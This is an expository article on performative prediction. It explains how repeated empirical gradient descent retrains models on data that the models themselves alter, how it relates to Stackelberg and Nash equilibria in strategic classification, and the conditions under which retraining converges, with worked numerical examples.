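# Performative prediction and repeated empirical gradient descent: how the method handles strategic responses and what it assumes

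## What happens when people react to the model that scores them?

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models that change what they predict. A forecast of light traffic on one road draws drivers to it. When a platform expects a viewer to like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the viewer becomes more likely to click on it. In machine learning, the subject dates from 2020, when four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave it a mathematical form. Their paper, *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), analysed several ways of retraining a model on data that its use has altered. One of them is repeated empirical gradient descent (REGD), which adjusts the model slightly after each fresh batch of data.

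The motivating example is a bank that estimates how likely each loan applicant is to default and charges more interest to those it considers risky. Higher interest makes a loan harder to repay, so a high estimate helps cause the default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) separates this effect from a second one, in which applicants learn what the model rewards and change their payment patterns to suit. The bank could perhaps handle the first effect by predicting default at each given interest rate. The second is harder to handle because the correlations in the bank's old records stop holding.

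### What ordinary training takes for granted

A bank that trains such a model starts from records of past customers. Each record z pairs a list of features x (income, age, number of credit lines) with an outcome y, which is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 otherwise. The model is a formula that turns x into a predicted probability of default. Its parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the weight on income.

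A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model with parameters θ is about record z. Under squared loss, for instance, a predicted probability of 0.1 costs 0.01 if the customer repays and 0.81 if the customer defaults. The model's risk is its average loss over a whole population, or distribution, Q:

Risk(θ, Q) = expected value of ℓ(z; θ) over records z from Q

Risk minimization means choosing the θ that makes this number as small as possible. Software often approaches the minimum through gradient steps. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as θ changes. Each step averages the gradient over the data and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction.

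All this assumes that the customers the bank will score come from the same population as the customers in its records. Practitioners call a mismatch between the two distribution shift, and they usually respond by collecting newer data and retraining. Many things can shift a population, such as a recession, but Perdomo and colleagues isolate a single cause, the bank's own model. In that case, each retrained model can shift the population again.

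The main device is the distribution map, D(θ), which assigns to each set of model parameters θ the distribution of features and outcomes that results when the bank deploys the model with those parameters. Deploying the model means putting it into use so that people can react to it. Adjusting it privately does not change the distribution.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the founding paper, that the map D(θ) assumes no particular mechanism. It covers applicants disguising their finances, interest rates causing defaults, or both. Kehrenberg and colleagues list other matters that the definition leaves open. It does not specify how quickly people respond. Drivers may settle into a new traffic pattern within hours, while borrowers may take years to work out how to respond to a lending model. It also does not specify whether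 outcomes change along with features, or how much people know about the model. Formally, D depends on the exact value of θ, but few applicants would ever see that value, and most could react only to scores and decisions.

Under the map, the same model always induces the same distribution, no matter when the bank deploys it or what it deployed before. This strong assumption rules out applicants who can improve their finances only a little each year, starting from wherever last year's model left them. Researchers later added a form of memory to the framework to accommodate such applicants. The bank also generally does not know the map. It can deploy θ and collect records from D(θ), but it may not be able to tell from those records how people would have reacted to a different model.

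### Two meanings of a good model

If every model brings its own population with it, the natural way to judge a model is by its loss on that population. Perdomo and colleagues call this quantity the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk of all:

θ_PO minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over all θ

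A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces:

θ_PS minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over all θ

Here the distribution stays fixed while the model varies in the minimization. A bank that deploys θ_PS, gathers new data and refits will get θ_PS back (or, if several models tie for the best fit, find none better), so it has no reason to switch. Stable models are in this sense fixed points of retraining.

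A stable model fits the data that result from its own deployment at least as well as any other model does. It may still not be optimal, because another model might do better on the data that would result from deploying that model instead. An optimal model may not be stable, since another model may fit the optimal model's data better, even though deploying that other model would change the data and remove its advantage.

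An example with two models shows both failures at once. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on any given set of customers, but using A leads the bank to charge steep interest rates. Those rates push borderline customers into default almost at random, which makes everyone harder to predict.

| Model in use | Loss of A on the resulting data | Loss of B on the resulting data |
|---|---|---|
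| A | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Model B is optimal, with a performative risk of 0.15 against 0.20 for A, but a bank that starts with B and retrains will end up with A. It switches because A has a lower risk on the data collected under B (0.10 against 0.15). It then stays with A because A also has a lower risk on the new data collected after the switch (0.20 against 0.25 for B).

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference with a decomposition. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Then

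PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The term outside the brackets is the candidate's loss under present conditions, and reducing it is called learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving the population, which is called steering. For a bank that now uses A and is considering B, the sum is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, because B fits today's customers worse than A does but deploying it would make customers easier to predict. Ordinary retraining tries to reduce only the learning term.

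Stability is therefore much easier to check than optimality. The bank can collect data under its current model, fit the best alternative and compare the two. It would have to know how every other model would perform after deployment to certify that its own is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing one hears challenges what one believes. Stability and optimality are sure to coincide only when D(θ) is the same for every θ, and both then reduce to ordinary risk minimization. Otherwise, how far apart stable and optimal models can be depends on the loss and on how strongly people react.

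### Applicants as players in a game

Much of the research on D(θ) concerns people who change their features on purpose. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so it could be a useful feature in an admissions model, at least until parents learn about it and buy books just to raise the count.

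The paper turns this into a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f, which labels each possible set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has features x, knows f, and may change x to some x′ at a cost c(x, x′). Contestant's best response is the x′ that maximizes

f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2. If leaving features unchanged has zero cost, a rejected contestant therefore changes them only when some change that wins acceptance has a cost below 2, and an accepted contestant changes nothing. Jury's payoff is the probability that f, applied to the altered features, gives the label that was correct for the original ones. The original label is the target because a student who buys books to get accepted, for example, does not become a better student by buying them.

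A Stackelberg competition is a game from economics in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then reacts. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy with the best outcome for itself, given that the follower responds in its own interest.

Four years earlier, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had applied the same structure to spam. An email provider commits to a filter, and senders rewrite their messages in response. To choose well, the provider works out how senders would respond to each possible filter and picks the one that does best after the response. Brückner and Scheffer preferred this to a model in which the sender's gain always equals the provider's loss, which they considered too pessimistic because a fraudster wants profit and has no interest in the provider's error rate as such. They also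 preferred it to a model in which both sides move at once, because that assumes senders know nothing about the filter, when in practice they can probe it.

Looking ahead in this way is computationally demanding. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal learning algorithms for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change depends on the difference between a value attached to the new features and a value attached to the old. For general cost functions, they proved that even approximating Jury's best payoff is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P equals NP.

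Perdomo and colleagues showed that strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. In this case, D(θ) is the distribution obtained by drawing an applicant (x, y) from the population as it was before any model and replacing x with the applicant's best response to the deployed model, while y stays the same. The best response is the x′ that maximizes u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is the benefit of presenting features x′ to that model and c is now the cost of reaching x′ from x. The bank's expected loss after everyone has responded is the performative risk, Risk(θ, D(θ)). A Stackelberg leader looks for the classifier with the smallest loss after the response, which is by definition the performative optimum.

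A stable classifier corresponds to a different equilibrium of the same game, a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. The applicants have responded as well as they can to the bank's model, and the model is the bank's best fit to their altered features. The bank takes those features as given, whereas a Stackelberg leader would anticipate how they change with the model.

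Best responses only describe what applicants do in this account, and a bank that retrains never has to compute them. Perdomo and colleagues' convergence results require conditions on the loss and a limit on how far the population moves when the model changes, but they do not require a particular cost function.

### The older problem of public forecasts

Economists worried that predictions could change outcomes long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast published with enough authority would set off economic activity that altered the outcome. He thought the same problem applied to social predictions in general.

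In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) and Herbert Simon, in separate papers, gave a formal reply by asking whether a forecast could take its own effect into account and still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Simon studied election forecasts. Let P be the published forecast and R(P) the outcome that follows its publication, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A public forecast is correct if R(P) = P, which means that P is a fixed point of R.

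If the curve R has no jumps, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it leads to. On a square plot with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the two are equal along the diagonal. R starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal along the way. With several variables, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

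Suppose a candidate would win 60 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing a forecast of P changes the share to 0.6 − 0.2P because some voters rally to whoever is behind. A forecast of 60 percent would be wrong because the candidate would then get 48 percent, but a forecast of 50 percent would be exactly right.

The argument has gaps that matter for a bank. A forecaster who wants to publish the right number must know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that a correct forecast might therefore exist without anyone ever finding it. The argument also assumes continuity, which can fail. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of physicians who treat every patient whose predicted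 risk exceeds a threshold. A tiny change in the score can then switch treatment on or off, so the likely outcome jumps and a stable model may not exist. Finally, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate prediction of social events is always efficiently achievable, however the predictions affect the data, but that such predictions are often undesirable.

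In the 1954 setting, a correct forecast leaves no error to reduce. A bank's machine learning model, however, has a limited number of parameters and will misjudge some customers even at a fixed point. Another model might do better, so a stable model is not necessarily optimal.

Proving that a fixed point exists does not provide a procedure for reaching it. In the election example, a forecaster could publish each result as the next forecast. If the first forecast is 60 percent, the outcomes are 48, 50.4, 49.92 and so on, approaching 50. But if voters reacted more strongly, so that R(P) = 1 − P, the fixed point would still be 50 percent and the same routine would alternate between 60 and 40 forever. A bank that retrains on the data its last model produced follows much the same routine, but updates a vector of parameters instead of one number. Perdomo and colleagues asked under what conditions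 this routine converges to a stable model.

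## How does repeated empirical gradient descent work, and what does it approximate?

Perdomo and colleagues studied four versions of the retraining routine, which differ in how far the bank moves its model after each batch of data and in whether the bank uses data from the whole population or only a sample.

### Four ways to retrain

In repeated risk minimization (RRM), the bank deploys a model, observes the population that results, and then deploys whichever model fits that population best. If θₜ is the model deployed in round t, the next one is

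θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

Finding the exact minimizer can take a lot of computation, and the bank has to start again as soon as the population changes. In repeated gradient descent (RGD), the bank takes a single gradient step on the current data and then deploys the updated model.

Both procedures are idealized because they average over everyone in D(θₜ). A real bank has records of only nₜ customers. Repeated empirical risk minimization (RERM) and repeated empirical gradient descent (REGD) are the same procedures, but they average over those records instead.

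| | Whole population | Finite sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full refit | RRM | RERM |
| One gradient step | RGD | REGD |

The REGD update is

θₜ₊₁ = Π(θₜ − η gₜ)

where gₜ is the average of ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) over nₜ records z drawn from D(θₜ). The symbol ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) stands for the gradient of the loss on record z with respect to the model's parameters. The step size η is a positive number that sets how far the parameters move for a gradient of a given size. The projection Π keeps the parameters within the range that the bank allows. If the bank limits every weight to between −1 and 1, for example, and a step would take one weight to 1.3, the projection sets it back to 1. In general, it replaces forbidden parameters with the nearest allowed ones. RGD has the same formula, with the population average in place of gₜ.

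Researchers use these names inconsistently. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses RGD for a loop that draws a finite sample in each round, which Perdomo and colleagues would call REGD.

### One round of the procedure

A bank that uses REGD repeats the following steps:

1. It deploys the model with parameters θₜ.
2. It waits while people react and the population settles into D(θₜ).
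3. It draws a fresh sample of nₜ records, each with features and an outcome.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss on each record at θₜ and averages the results.
5. It moves the parameters one step against that average, projects them if necessary, and deploys the new model.

Step 2 assumes that people finish reacting before the bank retrains. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied what happens when people adapt at their own pace. Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. A spammer then gains little by tailoring messages to the current filter and does better to plan for the filter that retraining will produce. This makes the spammers the leaders of the game and the provider the follower, which REGD as defined rules out.

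Step 3 can also take time. A bank sees new applicants' features immediately, but as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it may have to wait several years to find out who defaults.

In step 4, the bank works out how its loss on these particular records would change if it adjusted the parameters and the records stayed as they are. Izzo and colleagues write the full gradient of the performative risk as a sum of two parts:

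gradient of PR(θ) = effect of changing the predictions on the current data + effect of moving the data

The two parts correspond to learning and steering, and RGD and REGD use only the first. The bank can compute the first part from the records and its own loss function, but it would need to know the distribution map to compute the second. Izzo and colleagues' algorithm estimates the second part from how the data changed over earlier deployments, but this requires assuming a particular family of distributions.

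### A worked example

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) tests retraining on a problem small enough to solve by hand. The model is a single number θ. The data are numbers z from a normal distribution with mean 10 + εθ, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². For example, θ could be the price in a published guide, and z the prices that sellers then ask. Let ε be 0.5, so that raising the guide price by 1 raises the average asking price by 0.5, and let the first guide price be 10.

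The number with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the data. Under RRM, the publisher therefore sets each new guide equal to the current average price:

θₜ₊₁ = 10 + 0.5θₜ

If the guide starts at 10, it moves to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75. It stops changing when θ = 10 + 0.5θ, which means θ = 20. Each round halves the distance to 20.

For RGD, the gradient of ½(z − θ)² with respect to θ is θ − z. Its average over the population is θₜ − (10 + 0.5θₜ), or 0.5θₜ − 10. With a step size of 0.5, the update is

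θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 0.5(0.5θₜ − 10) = 0.75θₜ + 5

| Updates so far | Guide under RRM | Guide under RGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 14.375 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 15.78 |
| Limit | 20 | 20 |

RGD also tends to 20, but each round removes only a quarter of the remaining distance. RRM comes within 0.1 of the limit after 7 updates and RGD after 17.

For REGD, suppose that prices have a standard deviation of 1 and that the publisher samples 100 of them per round. The sample average then differs from the true average by an error eₜ with a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. The step size halves this error before it enters the new guide:

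θₜ₊₁ = 0.75θₜ + 5 + 0.5eₜ

Fresh errors arrive in every round, so the guide never comes to rest. It approaches 20 and then hovers around it. To find how widely it hovers, let v be the variance of θ once the early rounds no longer matter. Multiplying θ by 0.75 multiplies its variance by 0.5625, and the new error adds 0.25 × 0.01. The variance stays the same from one round to the next when

v = 0.5625v + 0.0025

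This gives v ≈ 0.0057, or a standard deviation of about 0.08, compared with about 0.12 from the same calculation for RERM. A full refit passes all of the sampling error into the next guide, while the half-step passes on only half.

In this example, the omitted part of the gradient changes the steepness of the slope but not its direction. At θ = 10 the average price is 15, so the guide is 5 too low and the RGD gradient is −5. If prices stayed fixed, a small increase in the guide would reduce the loss at a rate of 5. But prices rise half as fast as the guide, so the gap closes at half the speed and the performative risk falls at a rate of only 2.5. The omitted part is therefore +2.5. Both parts are zero at θ = 20.

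The result depends on when the publisher releases the guide as well as on the number of steps. After the first RGD step, from 10 to 12.5, if the publisher takes a second step without releasing the new guide, the average price stays at 15 and the step leads to 13.75. If the publisher releases the guide of 12.5 first, the average price rises to 16.25 and the second step leads to 14.375. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call procedures that take many private steps between deployments "lazy deploy". With enough private steps, lazy deploy comes close to RRM, because the steps approach the best fit to the current data, which here is 15. "Greedy deploy" updates and redeploys the model after each record. This is REGD with a sample of one, except that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues shrink the step size over time.

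So far the projection has had no effect. If the guide could not exceed 15, every procedure would end at or near 15, because the average price there would be 17.5 and 15 would be the closest allowed guide. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues excluded such cases from their convergence proof for RGD by assuming that the stable model lies inside the allowed range. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a proof that does not need this assumption.

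### What stands in for what

Discussions of REGD as an approximation can refer to any of four substitutions, and only two of them belong to the procedure itself.

| What the bank has | What it stands in for | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | A full refit | REGD |
| A finite sample | The whole population | REGD |
| A stable model | The Stackelberg equilibrium | The equilibrium that retraining reaches |
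| A smooth formula for what people want | Their real preferences | The simulation that supplies the responses |

Perdomo and colleagues introduced RGD as a "computationally efficient approximation of RRM" that replaces each refit with a gradient step. In the price example, the only drawback of this substitution is that it takes longer. For a convex loss, whose graph is bowl-shaped or flat, the two procedures also have the same resting points, because the average gradient on a model's own data is zero exactly when no other model fits those data better, at least away from the edge of the allowed range. However, RGD saves only computation. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that it does not reduce the number of times the bank must observe D, since each step still needs a new deployment or a new run of a simulation.

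Small gradient steps can converge when full refits do not. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, the loss is zθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the mean of z depends linearly on θ. Suppose that mean is 1 + 2θ. The best fit is θ = −1 when the mean is positive and θ = 1 when it is negative. Deploying 1 makes the mean 3, so RRM moves to −1. Deploying −1 makes the mean −1, so RRM moves back to 1 and keeps alternating. RGD with a small step size converges to −0.5, where the mean is zero and every model has the same average loss on the resulting data.

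REGD uses a sample in place of the whole population, so the deployed model contains sampling error. Because people react to that model, the error also changes the population from which the next sample comes, which does not happen in ordinary training. If prices in the example did not respond to the guide (ε = 0), the same procedure would fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 0.06 instead of 0.08. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, with large enough samples and a population that does not react too strongly, REGD very probably reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model and stays there.

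The guarantee applies when each round uses a fresh sample. In simulations, researchers often keep one set of original records and recompute how those same people would react to each new model, so the same sampling error recurs in every round. With 100 fixed sellers whose original prices average m, the price guide would converge to 2m instead of 20. Since m typically differs from 10 by 0.1, the guide would typically differ from 20 by 0.2, and further rounds would not reduce that error.

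**A stable model for the Stackelberg equilibrium.** A stable model can differ from the Stackelberg equilibrium, which minimizes performative risk. In Izzo and colleagues' example, RGD goes to −0.5, but the performative risk is θ(1 + 2θ), which is lowest at −0.25. Larger samples would bring REGD closer to −0.5 rather than to the optimum. In the price example, the stable guide is also optimal, because the performative risk is ½ + ½(10 − 0.5θ)², which is lowest at θ = 20.

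The match between stable models and Nash equilibria extends beyond strategic classification. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves it for a forecaster whose published probabilities affect the event being forecast. The paper also describes a version of the game with a leader and a follower, which produces performatively optimal forecasts instead. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result for a decision-maker and a single agent who responds to the decision.

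Kehrenberg and colleagues identify the Nash equilibrium with the performative optimum, which can mislead. This is correct if the applicants' strategy is a complete rule for responding to any model, since the bank then knows that changing the model will change the features, but not if their strategy is the set of features they actually present, which retraining takes as given.

When researchers simulate strategic applicants, they need a rule for how each one changes features. Real applicants presumably care about the yes-or-no decision. A small change in someone's features usually leaves that decision as it was, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide a computer's search for a better response. Researchers commonly assume instead that applicants value the continuous score behind the decision and will change their features for any improvement in it. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025)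 observe in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* that Perdomo and colleagues' simulation effectively does this. The resulting behaviour differs from a true best response in ways that affect accuracy.

None of this is part of the REGD update, which uses only records drawn from D(θₜ). But if those records come from a simulation, any errors in the simulation will affect the result. Suppose the price publisher trains on simulated sellers with ε = 0.5, while real sellers have ε = 0.6. REGD will settle close to 20, the stable guide for the simulated sellers. Real sellers will respond to a guide of 20 with an average price of 22, and the stable guide for them is 25. Drawing more simulated prices would make the publisher more certain of 20 without correcting the error.

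### Does REGD approximate people's best responses?

Geary, Gao and Gouk make two statements about REGD that seem to conflict. In their introduction, they write that it "can be used for approximating the best response" to non-linear classifiers, such as neural networks. A page later, they write that REGD approximates the classifier with the lowest empirical risk, and that it needs black-box access to a routine that computes strategic responses. With black-box access, the bank can put in a classifier and a person's features and get back the altered features, without seeing how the routine works. Since REGD needs this routine, it can hardly be what computes the responses.

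The first statement makes sense if "REGD" refers to the whole simulation in which Perdomo and colleagues studied strategic applicants. That simulation contains two nested optimization problems: each applicant looks for a best response, and the bank looks for parameters with a low loss on the altered features. The applicants' part uses the smooth score, so it does approximate a best response. This reading also fits Geary and colleagues' later comparison, because their new method is a way to compute responses, and they call it less conservative and more cost-efficient than that of Perdomo and colleagues.

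The second statement uses the name as Perdomo and colleagues defined it, to mean only the bank's training procedure. Geary and colleagues use it the same way in their experiments, where they train classifiers with REGD and plug in three different response routines. One leaves everyone's features unchanged. Another is the gradient response, in which applicants value the continuous score. The third is their new Lagrangian response, which searches for the lowest-cost change that wins acceptance within the applicant's budget. The training procedure is the same for all three, so REGD does not itself compute the responses.

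This narrower sense is better because REGD also applies where people are not gaming anything and there is no best response to approximate. The broader sense probably survives because both parts of the simulation can use gradients, although the applicants' gradient is with respect to features and the bank's is with respect to parameters. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, confusion also arises because published work often leaves unclear whether the samples come from a simulation, which needs a response routine, or from real deployment, which doesn't.

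Even the second statement conflates two classifiers. Geary and colleagues want the Stackelberg solution for the sample, but REGD moves toward a stable classifier, which may be different. In a follow-up, *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) separate the two. They split the gradient into a direct part, computed on the altered features as if these were fixed, and an indirect part, which accounts for how the features change with the classifier. Leaving out the indirect part gives a version of REGD. They add that alternating between responses and refits approaches a Nash equilibrium, and that it is unclear how well this approximates the Stackelberg equilibrium in practice.

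To include the indirect part, the bank must calculate how each person's altered features would shift with a small change in θ, which requires knowing the mathematics inside the response routine. REGD doesn't calculate this shift, so it can treat the routine as a black box or use real people in its place. A bank unhappy with its results could make the response routine more realistic, which would give REGD better data to train on, but REGD would still move toward a stable classifier. The bank would have to change the training procedure to aim for the Stackelberg equilibrium instead.

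## When does retraining settle down, and why?

In the price example, retraining settled because sellers moved their prices only half as far as the publisher moved the guide. If they had moved just as far (ε = 1), refitting would have raised the guide by 10 every round without end. Perdomo and colleagues worked out how weak the reaction must be for retraining to converge. This limit depends on the shape of the loss function, because a small change in the data moves the best fit less when the loss is sharply curved.

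### The three conditions

The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

Here ‖θ − φ‖ is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters, and W is the earth mover's distance between the two populations. If one distribution is a heap of earth to be reshaped into the other, W is the least work needed, where work is the share of earth moved times the distance it travels. Similar models must therefore lead to similar populations. In the price example, raising the guide by 1 shifts the whole distribution of prices by 0.5, so the map is 0.5-sensitive.

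The loss is γ-strongly convex if, for every record z and any two models,

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; φ) + ∇ℓ(z; φ)·(θ − φ) + (γ/2)‖θ − φ‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The first two terms on the right describe a flat sheet that touches the graph of the loss at φ, and the last term adds a parabola to that sheet. The loss must rise above the sheet at least as fast as the parabola does, so its graph is a bowl with no flat stretches.

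The loss is β-jointly smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in either the parameters or the record. This rules out kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. In the price example, the gradient is θ − z, which changes one for one with both the guide and the price, so β and γ both equal 1.

For full refits, whether retraining settles down depends on the ratio ρ = εβ/γ. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that rescaling a problem does not change this ratio. If the publisher wrote the guide in cents and left the prices in dollars, ε and β, the rate at which the gradient changes with prices, would each fall by a factor of 100, and the curvature γ would fall by a factor of 10,000.

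Strong convexity is demanding because it must hold for each record separately. Many combinations of weights give the same prediction for a single loan applicant, and therefore the same loss on that applicant's record. For this reason, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, treat squared loss and logistic loss as convex but not strongly convex on every record. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large parameters, such as (α/2)‖θ‖², which adds α to the curvature.

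A large enough penalty can bring ρ below 1, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that it may also remove the equilibria worth finding. Suppose sellers raised their prices by 1.5 for every increase of 1 in the guide. With a penalty of ½θ², each refit would set the guide to half the average price. The guide would converge to 20, but sellers would then ask 40 on average.

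### Why refitting converges

Let G(θ) be the model that fits the data best after the bank deploys θ. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under the three conditions,

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

So if ρ is 0.5, refitting two models at least halves the distance between them. To see why, let a = G(θ) and b = G(φ), and let g_θ(b) be the average gradient at b over the data that θ induces.

1. Model a is the best fit to θ's data, so moving from a toward b cannot at first reduce the loss on those data. Strong convexity makes the slope along that path rise by at least γ per unit of distance. At b, therefore, g_θ(b)·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖².
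2. Model b is the best fit to φ's data, so moving from b toward a cannot at first reduce the loss on those data. Therefore g_φ(b)·(b − a) ≤ 0.
3. Subtracting gives [g_θ(b) − g_φ(b)]·(b − a) ≥ γ‖b − a‖². Both gradients belong to the same model, b, and differ only because the data differ.
4. By joint smoothness, the quantity ∇ℓ(z; b)·(b − a) changes by at most β‖b − a‖ when a record z moves by one unit. Its averages over the two populations can therefore differ by at most β‖b − a‖ times the earth mover's distance, which is at most ε‖θ − φ‖.
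5. Together, steps 3 and 4 give γ‖b − a‖² ≤ εβ‖b − a‖‖θ − φ‖. Dividing both sides by γ‖b − a‖ gives the result. (If a and b are the same model, there is nothing to prove.)

Step 4 relies on one direction of Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a theorem that links the earth mover's distance to differences between averages. If moving a record by one unit changes some quantity by at most K, and the earth mover's distance between two populations is W, then the average of that quantity differs between them by at most K times W.

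Banach's fixed-point theorem completes the argument. If a map shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly leads there from any start. When ε < γ/β, there is therefore exactly one stable model, and after t rounds of RRM

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this result as an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 theorem on public forecasts, because it also gives a way to reach the fixed point.

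The guarantee weakens quickly as ρ approaches 1. The distance falls to 1 percent of its starting value within 7 rounds when ρ is 0.5, within 44 when it is 0.9 and within 459 when it is 0.99.

### How fast can it go?

No proof could improve these figures without further assumptions. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that on some problems RRM shrinks the distance no faster than ρᵗ. The price guide is a simple example, since each refit exactly halves the guide's distance from 20.

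Khorsandi and colleagues also considered a bank that refits on a weighted combination of data from all its earlier deployments. They proved that for some problems no choice of weights makes the distance shrink faster than (ρ/2)ᵗ, up to a constant factor. The same limit applies if the bank also penalizes each refit for moving far from the previous model.

The proof uses a long chain of parameters, all starting at zero, in which the data for each parameter depend only on that parameter and the one before it. The first refit can move only the first parameter, the second only the first two, and so on. After t rounds, all parameters after the first t are still zero, however the bank weights its old data. A single gradient step can also reach only one more parameter, so RGD would have the same limit on this problem.

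RRM's convergence rate is still far from the (ρ/2)ᵗ limit that Khorsandi and colleagues proved. At ρ = 0.9, a method that reached this limit would reduce the distance to 1 percent of its starting value in about 6 rounds instead of 44.

### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues gave an example of failure for each condition. In the simplest, the model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − θ)², and the outcome y is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. For example, a school might predict each pupil's chance of failing and give extra help whenever the prediction is at least ½. Suppose pupils always pass with the help and always fail without it. If the school predicts 1, everyone passes, and retraining changes the prediction to 0. Everyone then fails, and retraining changes it back to 1. This cycle repeats forever, and no stable model exists.

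Here the loss is well behaved, but no finite ε bounds the reaction, because an arbitrarily small change in the prediction across ½ reverses every outcome. The example is extreme because all pupils get the same prediction. If predictions varied, a small change in the model might move only a few pupils across the threshold, and ε could be finite, though perhaps large.

Without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle no matter how weakly the data react to the model. Let the loss be βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let deploying θ produce the outcome y = εθ. Deploying a positive θ makes the outcome positive, so the loss is then lowest at −1, while deploying a negative θ makes it lowest at 1. RRM therefore alternates between 1 and −1 even if ε is 0.001, although the model θ = 0 is stable. Because the loss has no curvature, a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one end of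 the range to the other.

Small gradient steps would again converge where full refits do not, because each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηεβ. But they still need curvature. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues reversed the sign of the loss, let θ take any value, and set y = 1 + εθ. Each gradient step then multiplies the distance from the stable model by 1 + ηεβ, so a step of any size moves θ further away.

A kink in the loss can also keep retraining from settling. Perdomo and colleagues used the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. If C is large, refitting moves θ to the point where yθ = −1, because going further doesn't reduce the first term. With ε = 0.1, θ = 2 produces an outcome of 0.2, and the refit gives θ = −5. That produces an outcome of −0.5, and the next refit returns θ to 2, so retraining alternates between the two values.

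Finally, the reaction may be too strong for retraining to settle, even though the loss is smooth and curved. If sellers in the price example raised their prices by 1.5 for every increase of 1 in the guide, RRM would take the guide from 10 to 25, then 47.5, then 81.25, and it would keep rising. A stable guide exists at −20, but retraining moves away from it.

These examples show that retraining can fail when a condition does not hold, but it does not always fail. Sensitivity measures the size of the reaction but not its direction. Suppose sellers lowered their prices by 2 for every increase of 1 in the guide price, so that the average price was 10 − 2θ. Starting from 10, RRM would swing to −10, 30 and −50. RGD with a step size of 0.5 would go to 0, 5, 2.5 and 3.75, and converge to 3⅓, even though ρ is 2.

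### The gap for gradient steps

For RGD, Perdomo and colleagues first proved convergence only under a narrower condition. With a step size η of at most 2/(β + γ), they required

ε < γ / [(β + γ)(1 + 1.5ηβ)]

As the step size shrinks toward zero, this limit rises toward γ/(β + γ), still below the γ/β that suffices for RRM. They asked whether the gap reflected a real difference between the two procedures or was an artifact of their analysis.

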